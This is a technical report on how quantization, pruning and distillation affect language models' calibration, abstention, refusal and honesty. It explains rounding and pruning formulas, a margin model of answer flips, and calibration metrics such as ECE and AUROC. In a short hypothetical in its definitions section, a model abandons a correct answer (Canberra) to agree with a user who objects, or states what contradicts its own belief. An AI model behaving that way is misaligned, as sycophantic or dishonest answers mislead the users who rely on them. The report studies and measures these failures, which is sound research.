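# Whether calibration and honesty survive quantization, pruning and distillation

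## How models are compressed, and what counts as honest behavior

A language model uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits each. At that size, the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 take up 326 gigabytes of memory, as Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) note in *GPTQ*, and a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 15. To save memory, many people who run open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) use a compressed copy.

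There are three main ways to make a compressed model. Quantization stores each weight as one of a few allowed values. Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The 16-bit original is the *full-precision* model, and a *build* is a compressed copy made with a particular method, bit width and settings.

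People who compress models mostly check whether the compressed model still predicts text well and passes knowledge tests. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) criticize this habit in *UNICOMP*, their comparison of seven compression techniques. Neither check covers calibration or honesty, so a compressed model could score well on knowledge tests and still overstate its confidence, invent an answer where the original would have said "I don't know", or drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects. To interpret the evidence on whether this happens, readers need to know roughly what compression does to the weights and which behavior a given test measures.

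### Quantization

At 4 bits a weight can take sixteen values. The simplest scheme takes a group of neighboring weights, finds the largest absolute value among them, and derives a step size Δ from it. With N bits, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) write it like this in *AWQ*:

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ)

The file stores one whole number per weight and one Δ for the group, and the computer multiplies each whole number by Δ when it runs the model. For example, if the group's four weights are −0.40, 0.13, 0.08 and −0.02, the largest absolute value is 0.40. With 4-bit quantization, Δ is 0.40 divided by 2^(4−1), or 0.05.

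| Weight | Weight ÷ 0.05 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.15 | +0.02 |
| 0.08 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.10 | +0.02 |
| −0.02 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.02 |

The stored integers run from −8 to 7. If the largest weight had been +0.40, it would have rounded to 8, just outside the range. The more general formula in Kurt (2026), *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, clips such values to the nearest end of the range. One large weight also makes rounding coarser for the other weights that share its scale. If the first weight were −4.0, Δ would be 0.5 and the other three would all round to zero. Builds therefore use small groups, often of 32 or 128 weights, each with its own scale. Each extra bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance of the error by a factor of about four.

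A layer adds up many weights times their inputs, so rounding errors in different weights can cancel. Rounding each weight separately doesn't make use of this, but GPTQ does. It rounds the weights in order and, after each one, adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error. To keep the layer's output close to the original, Frantar and colleagues look for rounded weights Ŵ that minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W holds the original weights and X holds the inputs that reach the layer when sample text runs through the model. Suppose the second and third weights in the table, 0.13 and 0.08, always receive the same input. Together they contribute 0.21 times that input, which plain rounding turns into 0.25. GPTQ would round 0.13 up to 0.15, subtract the extra 0.02 from the next weight to get 0.06, and round that to 0.05. The pair would then contribute 0.20 times the input.

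AWQ instead gives finer effective resolution to the weights that multiply the largest inputs. Lin and colleagues tested this idea on OPT-6.7B, an older open model, at 3 bits. Plain rounding raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels at 16 bits lowered perplexity to 11.39 when they chose the channels with the largest inputs, but only to 22.37 when they chose those with the largest weights. A mix of 16-bit and 3-bit weights is hard for hardware to handle efficiently, so AWQ multiplies the important weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. Doubling 0.13 in the example gives 0.26, which rounds to 0.25. Halving the input then makes the weight act like 0.125, so the error shrinks from 0.02 to 0.005.

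GGUF is a file format rather than a rounding method. A GGUF build uses a preset to pack weights for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. Kurt describes the main presets, including Q4_0, the scheme in the table, in which 32 weights share a scale. The "K" presets group 256 weights into a super-block and compress the scales as well. Some also use more bits for some parts of the network than for others, so Q4_K_M comes to about 4.5 bits per weight. The maker of a build can also supply an importance matrix, a record of which weights matter most on sample text. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide recommends this as one way to recover lost quality.

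GPTQ, AWQ and the importance matrix all need that sample of text to decide which weights matter. Compression papers call it "calibration data" or a "calibration set", but it has nothing to do with whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A better name is *fitting data*. When von Rad and colleagues report that "task-specific calibration" improves reasoning in pruned models by up to 50%, they mean that they chose the fitting data to suit the task, not that they adjusted the models' confidence.

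The methods described so far are applied after training has ended. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding in the training process, so the weights can adapt to it. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the usual setup in *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training*. The training program keeps a full-precision master copy of the weights, rounds it for each forward pass, and applies the resulting corrections to the master copy. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its slope would give gradient descent no signal. The program therefore treats the function as a straight line when it calculates the corrections. Most quantization-aware training is a fine-tuning stage for an existing model, and *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) notes that it fits easily into supervised training but is less explored with reinforcement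 learning. Its effects on behavior are harder to interpret because the additional training can change how a model acts for reasons unrelated to the rounding.

Some developers now ship 4-bit weights themselves. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b, a DeepSeek release and Kimi K2 Thinking, the last of which went through quantization-aware training. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into separate "expert" blocks. The expert weights are stored at 4 bits and most other parts at higher precision. More often, third parties make the 4-bit copies. *QUASAR* (2026) documents five 4-bit builds of one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, each from a different maker: GPTQ, AWQ, a 4-bit floating-point format, GGUF with an importance matrix, and GGUF from quantization-aware training. "Qwen3.5-4B at 4 bits" could mean any of them, and a measurement on one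 is only weak evidence about the rest.

### Pruning

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. It worked well on the smaller networks of the past and works badly on large language models, and the reason is the one behind AWQ: a small weight on a huge input can matter more than a large weight on a tiny one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a method named Wanda that scores each weight by its size times the size of its input:

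S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

Here W_ij is the weight that carries input j to output i, and ‖X_j‖ is the overall magnitude of input j across the fitting data. A weight of 0.1 on an input of 50 scores 5, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of 1 scores 0.5. Wanda therefore deletes the 0.5 weight, whereas magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 weight. Such a gap in input size is realistic, since a few inputs in large language models are about 100 times larger than the typical one. Wanda ranks weights separately for each output and doesn't change the weights it keeps. SparseGPT, the other method that comes up most often, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removed.

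Pruning commonly removes 50% of the weights. In *unstructured* pruning, the zeros can fall anywhere. *Compression Trinity* (2026) defines the *2:4 pattern* as requiring at least two zeros in every block of four neighboring weights. The pattern is designed for NVIDIA chips that skip these zeros, and *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports nearly double the speed on large matrix multiplications. Restricting where the zeros can fall lowers accuracy. Sun and colleagues measured a mean accuracy of 60.0% on seven tasks for the original LLaMA-7B, 54.2% after unstructured Wanda pruning, 46.9% after magnitude pruning, and 48.5% after Wanda pruning with the 2:4 pattern. Larger models lose much less accuracy. LLaMA-2-70B went from 67.1% to 67.0% with unstructured Wanda pruning, and to 64.1% with the 2:4 pattern.

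Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of web text as their fitting data. This choice might matter for honesty, because a score computed on web text doesn't specifically protect the weights that a chat model uses when it declines a question.

### Distillation

Quantization and pruning start from the original weights, while distillation produces new ones by training a student model to learn from a teacher. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes several ways the student can learn.

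The simplest form of distillation trains the student on the teacher's written answers as if they were ordinary documents. This needs no access to the teacher's internals, but it discards the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a teacher, asked for the capital of Australia, assigns 70% probability to Canberra and 30% to Sydney. A student trained on the single answer "Canberra" gets no information about the teacher's uncertainty.

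Imitating the teacher's probabilities keeps the doubt. At each position the student minimizes

ℓ = −Σ q(a) log π(a)

where the sum runs over every possible next token a, q is the teacher's probability and π the student's. The loss is smallest when the two distributions match, so the student in the example would learn 70 and 30. The formula contains no term for whether the student has the knowledge that justified the 70. Minimizing it amounts to minimizing what statisticians call forward KL divergence, which pushes the student to cover every alternative the teacher supports. Some methods use reverse KL, which penalizes the student for putting probability where the teacher puts little. When a student is too small to match its teacher exactly, forward KL tends to spread its probability out and reverse KL tends to concentrate it, so the choice of loss might shift a student's confidence by itself.

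Both approaches usually train on text the student didn't write. In use, the student has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes, and may face situations its training never covered. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation learning: a learner with a small error rate ε on the teacher's own path can accumulate a total error that grows as εT² over T steps. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the teacher correct text the student generates. If the student takes a wrong step halfway through a piece of algebra, the teacher supplies its probabilities from that point on. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) makes the share of student-written text adjustable, from none to all. The quality of the correction depends on how well the teacher predicts what should follow a mistake it didn't make, and good predictions there aren't guaranteed.

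In practice, developers combine these methods. Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, describe NVIDIA's Minitron recipe, which prunes a model and then distills the original into the pruned version. They cut Llama 3.1 8B to about 4.5 billion weights, once by making each layer narrower and once by deleting 16 of its 32 layers. They then trained each version to match the original's probabilities on 94 billion tokens of text, compared with the 15 trillion used to train the original. They also used the recipe to cut Mistral NeMo 12B to 8 billion weights, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies pruning and distillation to a Polish model. To get chat models, Sreenivas and colleagues ran their own instruction and preference training on the compressed models. Some of a chat model's conversational habits therefore come from this last stage rather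 than from the original model, which makes it harder to establish what it inherited.

### Five properties

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated or implied confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. *Abstention* is declining to answer because the answer is unknown or cannot be determined. *Truthfulness* is saying things that are true. *Honesty* is saying what the model itself represents as true, whether or not it is right. *Sycophancy* is changing an answer to agree with a user who has given no new evidence.

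Honesty and truthfulness can differ. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" whenever someone neutrally asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. If an operator instructs it to tell customers that the capital is Canberra and it complies, the statement is truthful but dishonest by the definition above, because it contradicts what the model otherwise treats as true. Answering "Sydney" would have been honest but wrong.

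A different model says with 80% confidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia. It is well calibrated, since it is right on four in five of the questions where it reports 80% confidence. The user replies, "I'm pretty sure it's Sydney," and the model apologizes and agrees. Its calibration score would not have predicted this, because the score is based on first answers. The model has been dishonest if it still represents Canberra as the capital. If the user's remark actually changed its estimate, the model has not been dishonest, but its estimate was far too easy to change.

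Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests of "honesty" measure accuracy instead. Their own test first elicits what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that the test has more than 1,500 examples. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The "truthfulness" score that von Rad and colleagues use for compressed models averages scores for misinformation, hallucination and sycophancy, so a drop could come from any of the three.

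The distinction between truthfulness and honesty matters more for compressed models than for most. If the original model outputs "Canberra" as the capital of Australia and its 4-bit copy outputs "Sydney", rounding the weights may have damaged the stored fact. In that case, the copy is less truthful but no less honest. To check whether the copy has also become less honest, a tester has to elicit the belief again from the copy rather than rely on the original's.

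### Refusing and not knowing

A chat model might reply "I can't answer that" to each of three example requests in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026). One asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, without saying which film of that name. Another asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. The third asks for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. The paper counts all three replies as abstention, and the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) also defines abstention as refusing to answer for any reason, including harm. This report uses *abstention* only when the question is ambiguous or the knowledge is missing, as in the first two examples, and calls the reply to the lock-picking request a *refusal*.

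Refusal and abstention should be distinguished because whether a model should refuse depends on the request, regardless of what the model knows, while whether it should abstain depends on its knowledge, which compression can change. If a compressed model loses a fact, it should decline questions that the original was right to answer using that fact. A compressed model that abstains exactly as often as the original may therefore have got worse.

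Declining a question for lack of knowledge and refusing a harmful request partly overlap inside models. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of six models of 7 to 9 billion weights on 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one prompt that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one it should decline on safety grounds, and an answerable version of each. The shift from answering to declining pointed in similar directions for both behaviors, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. A detector trained on safety refusals recognized knowledge-based ones with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge-based refusals reached only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. The researchers kept only prompts on which all six models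 behaved as intended, so these are clear cases, and they did not test compressed models. Because the mechanisms are only partly shared, damage to one behavior may or may not affect the other, so a test of harmful-request refusal cannot stand in for a test of abstention.

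## Why small weight errors change some answers and not others

Rounding changes nearly every weight in a model, yet most of its answers stay the same. Which answers change depends largely on how close the original model was to giving a different one. The *margin* measures this closeness as the gap in log-probability between the model's preferred answer and the runner-up. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 62% and Sydney 38%, the margin is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. At 95% and 5%, it is about 3.

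### The margin model

Compression changes the log-probabilities of both answers, so it adds some error ε to the margin:

m′ = m + ε

The answer flips when ε pushes the margin past zero. An answer's log-probability depends on a huge number of rounded weights, each of which contributes a small error, so a reasonable starting point is to treat ε as Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s. The chance of a flip is then

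P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The formula uses the absolute value because some researchers measure the margin relative to the correct answer, which makes it negative when the original was wrong.

| Margin | Preferred answer is likelier by a factor of | Chance of a flip, s = 1 | Chance of a flip, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
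| 0.5 | 1.6 | 31% | 16% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.1% | practically 0 |

As long as the errors are small, an extra bit should roughly halve both the rounding step and s. Moderately confident answers then become much less likely to change, but an exact tie is equally likely to go either way at any precision.

*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) tests the curve directly on LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right. Rounding both the weights and the activations (the numbers that pass between layers) to 4 bits flipped 47% of LLaDA's token choices with a margin below 0.1 and 51% of Dream's. A Gaussian curve with one fitted scale differed from the observed flip rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points on LLaDA and 0.8 on Dream.

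### Churn and shift

A flip can turn a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose a is the share of items that go from right to wrong and b the share that go from wrong to right. As *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) points out, the flip rate is their sum and the change in accuracy is their difference:

churn = a + b

shift = b − a

The same arithmetic applies to any behavior with two outcomes, such as abstaining or answering. (When there are several wrong answers, a change from one to another is also a flip, although many studies leave it out.)

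Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, first documented how many of a language model's answers can change under compression while its accuracy stays nearly the same. They tested chat versions of Llama 2 and Yi on seven benchmarks under six quantization schemes. Accuracy mostly stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or the reverse. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the number of flips by 20 to 40%. When they pruned Llama 2 13B with Wanda or deleted its last layers, flips also rose steadily with little loss of accuracy.

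Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than right ones, so small weight errors change a larger share of them. This is why gains and losses nearly balance, even though a good model has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and a changed wrong answer on a four-option question can land on another wrong option. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 2 70B's preferred option led the runner-up by an average of 0.758 in probability when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. After 4-bit rounding with the bitsandbytes library, 5.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones. Suppose the original model had answered 650 of 1,000 questions correctly. The rounded copy would lose about 33 right answers and change about 46 wrong ones. If half of those 46 landed on the correct option, accuracy would fall by only one point, even though 56 answers had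 switched between right and wrong.

Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because it averages log-probabilities and symmetric errors cancel in an average.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, found that quantizing a reward model changed some of its choices but barely changed its accuracy. A reward model scores candidate replies so that developers can train on the scores or use them to select replies. The 4-bit copy of a model with 1 billion weights chose differently from the original on 119 of 2,985 pairs of replies. It introduced 60 errors and corrected 59, so accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%. *Chinese Decision* (2026) reports a similar result on a much larger test, with 307,900 decisions and 8-bit copies of three small models that choose among listed options. Each copy introduced between 948 and 1,240 errors and corrected a number in the same range,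 so accuracy changed by at most 0.018 percentage points.

The number of answers that flip over a whole test depends on how many are near a tie. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, approximates the share that flip as the density of margins at zero times the average size of the error, divided by two because only an error toward the tie can flip an answer. With s = 1, the average size of the error is 0.8. If 10% of items have a margin between 0 and 1, and the same share falls in each further unit, about 4% of answers flip. If that share is 40%, about 16% flip.

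Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, show how much this density can vary for a single model. They compressed Laya, a small model with 421 million weights that returns a probability for each listed option. Only 4% of synthetic items like those in its training had a margin below 1, and 4-bit rounding changed 4.3% of decisions on these items. On questions from public benchmarks, which were unlike its training, 59% had a margin below 1 and the same rounding changed 21.4% of decisions. Checking a build on easy, familiar material can therefore understate how many decisions will change on other questions. Tests of abstention deliberately include questions at or beyond the limits of a model's knowledge, where margins may well be smaller.

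Compression papers and leaderboards often report KL divergence, a measure of how far a copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's. Felicio found that flips grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence, so a copy with a quarter of the KL still has about half the flips. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, is easier to interpret. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the median ratio of flip rate to total variation was 1.05, so a total variation of 0.05 means about 5% of token choices change.

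None of these measures shows how much the changes matter. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B that had nearly the same flip rate on a set of math problems. Magnitude pruning had lowered one copy's accuracy by 33.3 points, while pruning with Wanda had raised the other's by 4.8. Many flips are also harmless. Shewale and colleagues had the reward model and its 4-bit copy each choose the best of 64 solutions to a math problem. The two picked different solutions for 50.3% of problems, but the final answer differed for only 4.5%.

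Some answers change for reasons other than compression. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) counts the flips caused by changing or restarting the software that runs a model. In two models that choose among fixed options, restarting one server program flipped up to 22 decisions with no change to the weights. The 8-bit GGUF builds flipped 21 and 25 decisions in llama.cpp, where the comparable noise floor, the number of flips from software alone, was zero. Unless a tester has measured the floor for the program in use, a few flips at 8 bits could come from the software alone. The 4-bit builds flipped more decisions than any other source did, by about 5 percentage points or more, so software alone does not explain their flips.

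### Noise, shrinkage or an offset

Shewale and colleagues tested the Gaussian formula on 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit method. They measured s from the two sets of scores instead of fitting it to the flips. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 cases, usually by 20 to 45%, but it correctly predicted that they occur mostly at small margins. In every case, at least 88.9% of the flips had a margin smaller than twice s. Larger models flipped less because fewer of their decisions were that close. In one family, the share of such close decisions fell from 24.9% at 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% at 8 billion.

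The formula did worse on judge models, which are ordinary chat models asked to pick the better of two replies. It predicted too *few* flips in two of six cases, though one miss was small. In the other, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed 37.6% of its verdicts, compared with a predicted 23.6%. Judges flipped at margins of three to five times s, where a Gaussian predicts almost no flips. The judges are more relevant to honesty because the models whose honesty is in question are also chat models. Kaya (2026) reports in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that Razan and Shivam (2026) found a similar shortfall when they compared random weight noise with real 4-bit error on the first token of a reply.

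Unequal noise might explain some of this. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found an average correlation of 0.82 between the paired methods' errors on passages of web text. Some inputs evidently cause larger errors whichever method compressed the model. If a tenth of items had s = 3 and the rest had s = 1, then 1.7% of answers with a margin of 3 would flip, compared with 0.1% if every item had s = 1.

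A rival account has quantization pulling margins toward zero. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose this in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, based on 16 language models. Khan and Tiwari give their formula as

m′ ≈ c·m + b

with c usually below 1. Shrinkage can't flip an answer by itself, because multiplying a margin by 0.8 doesn't change its sign. It brings answers closer to a tie, where noise or the offset b can flip them. It also makes a model less confident even where the answer stays the same, so the difference between the accounts matters for calibration. The next table adds shrinkage or an offset to the same noise, with s = 1.

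| Original margin | Noise only | Noise and shrinkage (c = 0.8) | Noise and offset (b = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 34% | 46% |
| 1 | 16% | 21% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Khan and Tiwari tested this account on Laya and found almost no shrinkage under rounding. As precision dropped from 8 bits to 3, the scale factor c stayed between 0.95 and 1.01, while the shift b fell from −0.02 to −1.23 and the standard deviation of the remaining noise grew from 0.14 to 2.47. They conclude that rounding lowers margins by a constant and adds noise.

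Part of that offset may come from how they measured it. After rounding, they compared the original model's preferred option with whichever other option then scored best. When there are several other options, an error will usually have raised the score of at least one, so even unbiased noise would lower the measured margin. Felicio tracked the original model's top two tokens at near ties and found almost no tendency for errors to reduce the margin. In the median case, 50.4% of the errors reduced it.

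Deleting layers, by contrast, did shrink Laya's margins. Without the top eight of its 28 layers, c was 0.11 and the model's confidence fell sharply, but only 2.4% of its decisions on the synthetic items changed.

Shewale and colleagues also found that margins shrank in some reward models. In the smallest model, plain 4-bit rounding reduced margins to about 60% of their original size. Yet adding c and b to the Gaussian formula improved its predictions of new comparisons in only 17 of 30 cases. Whether margins shrink seems to depend on the model and the compression method, and I would be wary of any single formula for the flip rate.

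Ranking answers by margin is much more dependable. When an answer that flipped is compared with one that didn't, the flipped answer had the smaller original margin about nine times in ten, both in Laya at 4 bits and in the reward models.

### Whether the particular rounding error matters

Noise with no preferred direction explains churn more easily than shift, because flips in the two directions cancel if equal numbers of items lie just on each side of a tie. Compressed models do sometimes shift, though not always in the same direction. Shewale and colleagues tested whether reward models chose correct solutions over persuasive wrong ones. Quantizing to the 4-bit format NF4 made one family worse at this (73 flips for the worse, 35 for the better) and another family better (13 for the worse, 41 for the better).

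Kaya tested where such a direction comes from. A model might respond the same way to any disturbance of a given size, or its response might depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors. Kaya measured refusal of harmful requests in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights, under two test conditions.

Kaya used 8-bit builds as the baseline for "no effect". They assigned almost exactly the same likelihood to reference text as the originals did. Even so, under one condition only 7 to 35% of their replies matched the original's token for token, depending on the model, and the label (complied or refused) changed on 3.0 to 10.1% of prompts. Kaya attributes this to small errors that change an early token and, through it, the rest of the reply. The overall compliance rate moved by no more than 1.2 points, and every confidence interval included zero. Label changes on several percent of prompts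 are therefore compatible with no net effect, so Kaya compares each 4-bit build's change in compliance rate with the 8-bit change.

Two 4-bit builds shifted clearly. Qwen2.5-3B complied more often under one condition, and Llama-3.2-3B complied less often under the other. Kaya then added artificial errors to full-precision models. The 4-bit build has weights W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error. One control flips the sign of the error, giving W − E. Others shuffle E within each group of 64 weights or replace it with Gaussian noise of the same overall size.

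| Version of the model | Qwen2.5-3B, change in compliance (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, change in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit build | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Sign-flipped error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled and Gaussian errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ build | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M build | −1.2 | +2.5 |

Flipping the sign of the errors moved both models the other way, although neither reversal was statistically significant by itself. Kaya also rescaled the real error to half and twice its size, and the shift grew roughly in proportion. Half the error made Llama-3.2-3B comply 5.8 points less often but barely changed its likelihood on reference text, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the drop in compliance.

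Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error, and that bits per weight don't predict it. The comparison between builds supports this, since Q4_K_M shifted neither model but another build with the same number of bits per weight shifted Qwen2.5-3B. The random controls are weaker evidence, because there were only six per model and single draws moved Llama-3.2-3B by anything from −7.3 to +6.5 points. Random errors can evidently shift behavior too, but not in a consistent direction.

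The margin model can accommodate this result with an offset that is fixed for each build. Every prompt runs through the same altered weights, so the errors on different prompts can share a common part:

m′ = m + b + ε

Here m is the margin of one behavior over another, positive or negative. Suppose that 10% of items lie in each unit of margin on both sides of the tie, and that s = 1. With b = 0, churn is 8% and the shift is zero. With b = 0.5, churn rises only to 9% but the shift is 5 points, so churn is a poor guide to shift. Reversing the rounding error would reverse the sign of b, and halving the error would halve b, which is about what Kaya observed.

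Kaya's design would work for studying honesty with few changes. A tester could label replies as abstaining or answering, or as holding firm or giving in to the user. To study calibration, the tester could use average confidence in place of a rate. Kaya's finding may not carry over, because Son and colleagues found that refusal and abstention share only part of their internal mechanism, and Kaya tested three small models. No one has tested whether a shift in abstention or sycophancy would reverse along with the rounding error.

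### Which behaviors should change first

*QuantiBias* (2026) applies the margin model to whole behaviors. In its tests, models kept refusing overtly harmful requests as precision fell, but bias in their open-ended answers got worse. The paper argues that alignment training directly reinforces refusal of overt harm and so gives it wide margins. If every margin behind a behavior is several times s, almost no answers flip. Kaya's shifts don't necessarily conflict with this, because many replies in that study were close to the boundary between complying and refusing.

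In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found that up to 21% of responses across 50 quantized models flipped between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score. Responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change when the original model was uncertain as when it was confident. They also intervened with preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, and report that the results support a causal link between uncertainty and flipping.

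Unequal margins can change how often a model abstains even when the noise has no direction and there is no offset. Suppose a model declines 100 questions, preferring "I don't know" to its best guess by a margin of 0.5, and answers another 100 with a margin of 3. With s = 1, about 31 of the abstentions turn into guesses, while almost none of the answers turn into abstentions. The abstention rate falls from 50% to about 35%. A knowledge test limited to the questions the model already answered would show almost no change. If the margins were reversed, the compressed model would decline more often than the original.

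The margin model therefore predicts that compression will first change behaviors with small margins, whether or not they involve honesty. A well-known fact may have a wide margin when the question is neutral and a much smaller one after the user objects. If abstaining and keeping a correct answer after an objection usually have smaller margins than recalling facts, they should start to fail before knowledge scores drop. If the margins are similar, honesty and capability should decline together.

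## Calibration after quantization and pruning

Compression can change a model's confidence in an answer without changing the answer, and a count of flips misses this. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that splits its probability 51% to 49% between two options and a compressed copy that splits it 95% to 5%. Both choose the same option, so they get the same score on that question in an accuracy test. But someone who uses the probability to decide whether to trust the answer would trust the compressed copy's answer much more.

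### How to measure confidence

To measure calibration, a tester collects answers that each come with a confidence between 0 and 1, and marks them right or wrong. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Suppose one bin holds 60 of 100 answers, with an average confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them right, and a second bin holds the other 40, with an average confidence of 0.6 and 50% right. ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.10.

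*Adaptive calibration error* (ACE) puts the same number of predictions in every bin, so no bin is nearly empty. It also checks the probability of every option and not only the chosen one:

ACE = (1 / KR) × Σ_k Σ_r |acc(r, k) − conf(r, k)|

K is the number of options and R is the number of bins. For option k in bin r, conf is the average probability the model gives that option, and acc is how often that option is correct.

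A low calibration error doesn't mean that confidence helps anyone find the mistakes. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every answer has an ECE of zero, but its right and wrong answers look the same. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the usual measure is AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

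AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means that confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 means that it doesn't separate them at all. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence in five, so AUROC is 0.83. The average confidence is 0.7 and the accuracy is 0.6. Subtracting 0.1 from every confidence would close that gap without changing the AUROC.

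Calibration error can also fall while a model gets worse. Suppose an overconfident model has an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.75, and compression lowers these to 0.85 and 0.74. The compressed model gets fewer answers right, but it is better calibrated because the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.15 to 0.11. If an underconfident model loses the same amounts, its calibration gets worse.

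| Model | Version | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Original | 0.90 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Overconfident | Compressed | 0.85 | 0.74 | +0.11 |
| Underconfident | Original | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| Underconfident | Compressed | 0.55 | 0.74 | −0.19 |

ECE is never smaller than the size of the gap in the last column. The two are equal when confidence is too high in every bin or too low in every bin. A change in ECE is therefore hard to interpret without also knowing the confidence and accuracy.

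A model's confidence can be measured from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, a number it states ("I am 90% sure"), or the agreement among several of its answers to the same question. Compression could affect one of these measures without affecting another. Most of the evidence concerns answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

### Answer probabilities

An early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024), used GPTQ to make 4-bit copies of models released in 2022 or 2023 (Mistral 7B, LLaMA-7B, and several sizes of BLOOM and OPT). It tested them on six question-answering and commonsense benchmarks. The table gives the results for HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

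| Model | Average confidence, 16-bit → 4-bit | Probability of the true answer, 16-bit → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B | 96.3% → 96.3% | 46.2% → 45.2% |
| OPT 6.7B | 96.5% → 96.5% | 50.4% → 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.9% → 96.9% | 61.1% → 59.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 96.8% → 96.5% | 56.8% → 53.7% |

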